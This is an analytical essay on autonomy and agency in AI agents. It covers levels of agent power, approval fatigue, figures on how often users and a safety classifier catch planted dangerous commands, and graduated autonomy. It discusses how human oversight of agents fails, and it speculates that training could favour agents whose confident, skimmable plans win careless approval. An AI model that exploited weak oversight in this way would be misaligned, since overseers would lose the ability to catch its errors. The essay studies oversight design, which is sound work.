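Agents with the same autonomy can differ greatly in the damage they can do. Feng and colleagues distinguish autonomy from agency, which depends on an agent's tools. In *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, Safin and Balta (2026) divide agency into five levels. At the lowest, the system only works on the text it is given. The next three add safe local tools, read-only access to outside sources, and the ability to make changes that are easy to undo, such as saving a draft. The highest level adds actions that are hard to undo, such as submitting a final form or making a payment.

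In this scheme, autonomy is about who decides, and agency is about what the system can reach and whether anyone can reverse what it does. A program that scans new laws all night and posts summaries has high autonomy and low agency. One that alters official records only when an official tells it to has low autonomy and high agency, since human approval doesn't make an action reversible. Safin and Balta argue that designers can't set the two independently in practice, because an agent with less supervision has fewer people to catch its mistakes and so should have less power to make serious ones.

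Reversibility can be hard to judge, though. In one of their examples, an agent sorts a public body's incoming documents and emails each one to the responsible department. They class the emails as reversible, partly because a recipient can notice that a document was misdirected. That is reasonable for an invoice, but once the wrong recipient has read somebody's medical report, forwarding it to the right department doesn't undo the disclosure.

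### One trip at five levels

Suppose a woman wants to spend four days in Lisbon in May for under £900, and the agent has access to a browser, her calendar and her bank card. The table shows what she sees at each level and what she can still reverse.

| Her role | How the trip comes together | What she sees | What she can still reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | She searches, chooses and pays; the agent summarises reviews when asked | Every option she looks at | Everything until she pays |
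| Collaborator | She picks the flight while the agent compares hotels and fills in forms | The shared plan and the agent's browser | Any choice or form, by taking over before payment |
| Consultant | The agent builds an itinerary and asks whether price or a late start matters more | The itinerary and the agent's questions | Any part of the plan, by asking for a change before payment |
| Approver | The agent chooses everything and stops at the payment page | The final selection and the price | The whole purchase, by refusing to pay |
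| Observer | The agent chooses and pays | A log, then the confirmations | Only what the airline and hotel will refund |

At the first four levels, she makes the last decision before any money leaves her account, but the decision differs at each level. As an operator, she has seen the alternatives. As an approver, she may see only "flight £210, hotel £480" and not learn that the agent rejected a room with free cancellation to save £30. She can refuse, but nothing on the page gives her a reason to. The agent has decided how much flexibility is worth to her, much as the recruiter's ranking program decided how much experience was worth.

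The observer's off-switch stops the agent from booking anything else but doesn't get her money back. If the fare is non-refundable, she would be no better off at level 1, where she paid for it herself. So the terms of the booking may matter more than the level. A level 5 agent that books only rooms with free cancellation and messages her a week before the deadline could be safer than a level 4 agent that proposes non-refundable rooms.

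Designers can make an action reversible even when the seller offers no way to undo it. Safin and Balta recommend "write staging", in which the agent produces a draft or provisional record that takes effect only after a separate step. A travel agent's 24-hour hold on a fare works the same way. Staging wouldn't make every action reversible, since the software agent may have typed the user's passport number into a booking site before she saw any proposal.

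### Whether approval wears down the approver

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the approver's role tends to undermine itself, even though it looks like a good compromise because the agent does the tedious work and a person keeps the important decisions.

1. Nobody can test an agent in advance against everything it might do, so people have to check its actions as it works.
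2. Checking them well takes attention, knowledge of the task and independent judgement.
3. Extended use of agents weakens all of these.
4. People therefore become worse at overseeing agents by overseeing them.

They give several reasons for the third premise. The user is pursuing her own goal while she judges whether each step is accurate and safe. The agent produces plans, reasoning and results faster than she can read them. After many requests she stops looking closely at what she approves, which they and others call approval fatigue. She also loses practice at the task itself, as Bainbridge's plant operators did.

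Mitchell and colleagues also fear a feedback loop, though they don't claim to have observed one. Developers may treat approval as a sign of success when they train or evaluate an agent. If tired users approve plans that sound confident and are easy to skim, training could favour agents that produce such plans, even if no developer intends it. Careless approval would then become even more likely.

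The third premise combines two kinds of decline, fatigue and loss of skill. Fatigue can set in within an hour, and rest should cure it. Loss of skill takes months and probably comes from no longer doing the work, rather than from approving it. A programmer who lets an agent run without any approvals loses just as much practice as one who spends all day approving its actions. Removing the approval prompts could therefore solve the fatigue without preventing the loss of skill. The evidence for loss of skill is also thinner, since Mitchell and colleagues rely largely on self-reports and on research into other uses of AI, including a small set of brain measurements from people writing essays.

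The paper considers the objection that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. It replies that a search engine returns a page for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise an action within a plan already under way. This is a good reason to expect users to learn more slowly, but it doesn't show that they will learn nothing.

Some of their remedies, such as planted errors and regular unassisted practice, also apply to people who supervise other machines. Others are to group related actions into a single review, give reviewers breaks, and choose reviewers who don't benefit from saying yes. A hospital or a bank could arrange much of this, but the woman going to Lisbon can't, because she is the only reviewer and she wants her holiday, so she benefits from saying yes.

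### How often people approve, interrupt and look away

Developers' records now give some idea of what users do. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* acknowledges that Claude Code's default prompts led people to stop paying close attention. Hyrax, a software vendor that summarised Anthropic's figures, reports that users approved 97 per cent of permission requests but rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code showed them before starting work.

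Hyrax infers that people read plans but approve prompts without reading them. That may be right, but an approval rate can't establish it. If 97 of every 100 requests are harmless, a perfectly careful user will approve those 97. People may also reject plans more often than prompts because plans involve matters of taste.

A test with planted dangerous commands is more informative. According to Hyrax, Anthropic's testers stopped 143 of 1,053 disguised dangerous commands, or 13.6 per cent. They stopped about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The automatic classifier that checks actions in auto mode stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent, with no decline over time.

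These numbers support Mitchell and colleagues on fatigue, but even the fresh testers missed about five commands in six, so fatigue is the smaller part of the problem. The company that ran the test also chose the commands and sells the classifier. Its production data are consistent with the test results: serious unintended harm occurred in 6.3 per cent of manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of auto-mode sessions. But users chose their own mode, and some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work.

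Many users had already stopped approving each step. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that 62 per cent of users had at some point switched off the approval prompts or told the program not to ask again about running commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts off. In August the company made auto mode the default for its individual and team plans, but not for large businesses.

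An earlier Anthropic study followed how users' habits change with experience. According to jc-aiwiki, a personal wiki that summarises the study, use of full automatic approval rose from 20 per cent among users with fewer than 50 sessions to over 40 per cent among those with 750 or more. The rate at which users interrupted the agent also rose, from 5 to about 9 per cent. Experienced users seem to have moved from approving each action (being in the loop) to monitoring the agent and intervening when needed (being on the loop). The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reprints text from the study, cautions that some of the shift may only reflect people adjusting the default settings to their taste.

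The interruptions are mild evidence against the most pessimistic reading of Mitchell and colleagues, since a person has to notice something to interrupt, but we can't tell from them how many necessary interruptions never happened. Most stretches of work were also short, with a median of 45 seconds, but the longest, about one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026.

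Careful reviewers have trouble catching an agent's mistakes even when they aren't tired. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a technology company to run several tasks at once with a web-browsing agent. Among completed attempts, the person and agent together got the wrong result in 1 of 9 pizza orders, 5 of 10 recipe collections, and 10 of 12 calculations of whether annual aquarium passes would save a family money. In the failed pizza order, the participant believed the log, which listed three added items, but the basket contained only two.

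The researchers then designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Another 12 participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's approach was reasonable. The groups were small, but the finding suggests that a clearer approval screen may not solve the problem.

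### Relaxing approval as agents prove reliable

Some researchers and developers are more optimistic about the same difficulties. They accept that nobody can approve every action in a long task, and propose graduated autonomy instead. People would approve actions that are risky, sensitive or hard to undo, monitor others as they happen, and review the rest in batches or with the help of another AI system. They would relax approval requirements only as an agent built a record of reliability.

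The designers of the document-sorting agent that Safin and Balta describe considered having an expert confirm every email before it went out. As the classifier became more accurate, they dropped this check from the working system and sent the expert only the documents the classifier was unsure about.

Graduated autonomy partly answers Mitchell and colleagues, because a person who sees three important requests a day is less likely to tire than one who sees 300 trivial ones. They make a similar recommendation, that users should save their attention for decisions that need human judgement. The disagreement is more about what counts as proof of reliability. If an agent's record consists of actions that tired users approved, those approvals may mostly reflect fatigue. The record is better evidence if someone has independently checked a sample of the agent's work.

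A clean record must also be long to show that an agent is reliable. An agent that makes a serious mistake in 1 per cent of bookings has about a 5 per cent chance of completing 300 in a row without one (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). Three hundred faultless bookings are therefore fairly good evidence that the error rate is below 1 per cent, but not that it is below 0.1 per cent. They are even weaker evidence of how the agent will perform on a kind of trip it has never booked, such as one that needs a visa, or after an update replaces the model.

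Margaret Mitchell and other colleagues took a firmer position in 2025, arguing that developers should not build fully autonomous agents. As Safin and Balta summarise the argument, the risk to people rises steadily with autonomy, and semi-autonomous agents with meaningful human oversight offer a better balance of risks and benefits.

The claim that risk rises with autonomy is most plausible for agents with the same tools. It fails for agents with different tools, since a fully autonomous program that only reads new laws endangers people less than a supervised one that moves their money. Even with the same tools, a supervisor lowers the risk only if she catches more errors than she introduces, and the 2026 paper by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi is largely about why she may catch so few. The two papers are consistent if developers can repair oversight. If they can't, a semi-autonomous agent with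 an exhausted approver has most of the dangers of a fully autonomous one, and the approver can be blamed for its errors.

Feng and colleagues are closer to the 2025 argument than their five levels suggest. They accept that the risks of level 5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases. They make exceptions for closed environments, where mistakes can't affect the outside world, and for tasks where human intervention would demonstrably make the result worse.

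### Changing levels in the middle of a task

A car may also switch between levels of automation on one journey, but its manufacturer decides when each feature is available. Under the British scheme, a self-driving car has to warn the person in the seat before it hands back control. With a software agent, the user can change the level herself, one kind of action at a time. If she clicks "don't ask again" when the agent requests permission to search for hotels, she becomes an observer of its searches but remains an approver of its payments.

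The agent can change the level too. Safin and Balta describe "escalation", in which a system working alone stops and asks for help because it is unsure. Their document sorter ran at level 5 when its confidence was high and dropped to level 4 when it wasn't. The level can also depend on the task and the site. OpenAI designed Operator to ask for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, to require active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and to refuse some high-risk tasks.

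This makes it harder to say whether a product is an assistance system or an autonomous one. At level 4, the Lisbon agent assists with the payment, which a person must approve, but chooses the hotel autonomously, and nobody reviews that choice unless she asks. Someone who believes in a difference of kind can still classify each action, but the agent may then switch between assisting and acting autonomously dozens of times in one afternoon. Someone who believes in a difference of degree needs to assign a level of autonomy to each kind of action at each moment, because an average would hide the one unreviewed payment that mattered.

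A more practical problem with a rule that assigns duties is that the user may not know what her duties are. In Claude Code, a user can give standing permission for a whole class of commands, even one broad enough to run almost any program. Anthropic explains that auto mode suspends these very broad permissions so that the classifier can check the commands, and restores them as soon as the user switches to another mode. Someone who leaves auto mode to get more control could therefore end up with commands that neither she nor the classifier checks.

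Responsibility for an action may also depend on a click she made hours earlier. If the agent pays for the wrong hotel at four o'clock under a permission she gave at ten, she didn't approve that payment, but she had decided that such payments didn't need her approval. Whether that decision was careless depends on what the agent had told her before she made it and on how clearly the button's label described what she was giving up. To judge this fairly, an investigator would need a log of the agent's actions and the permissions in force at each step.
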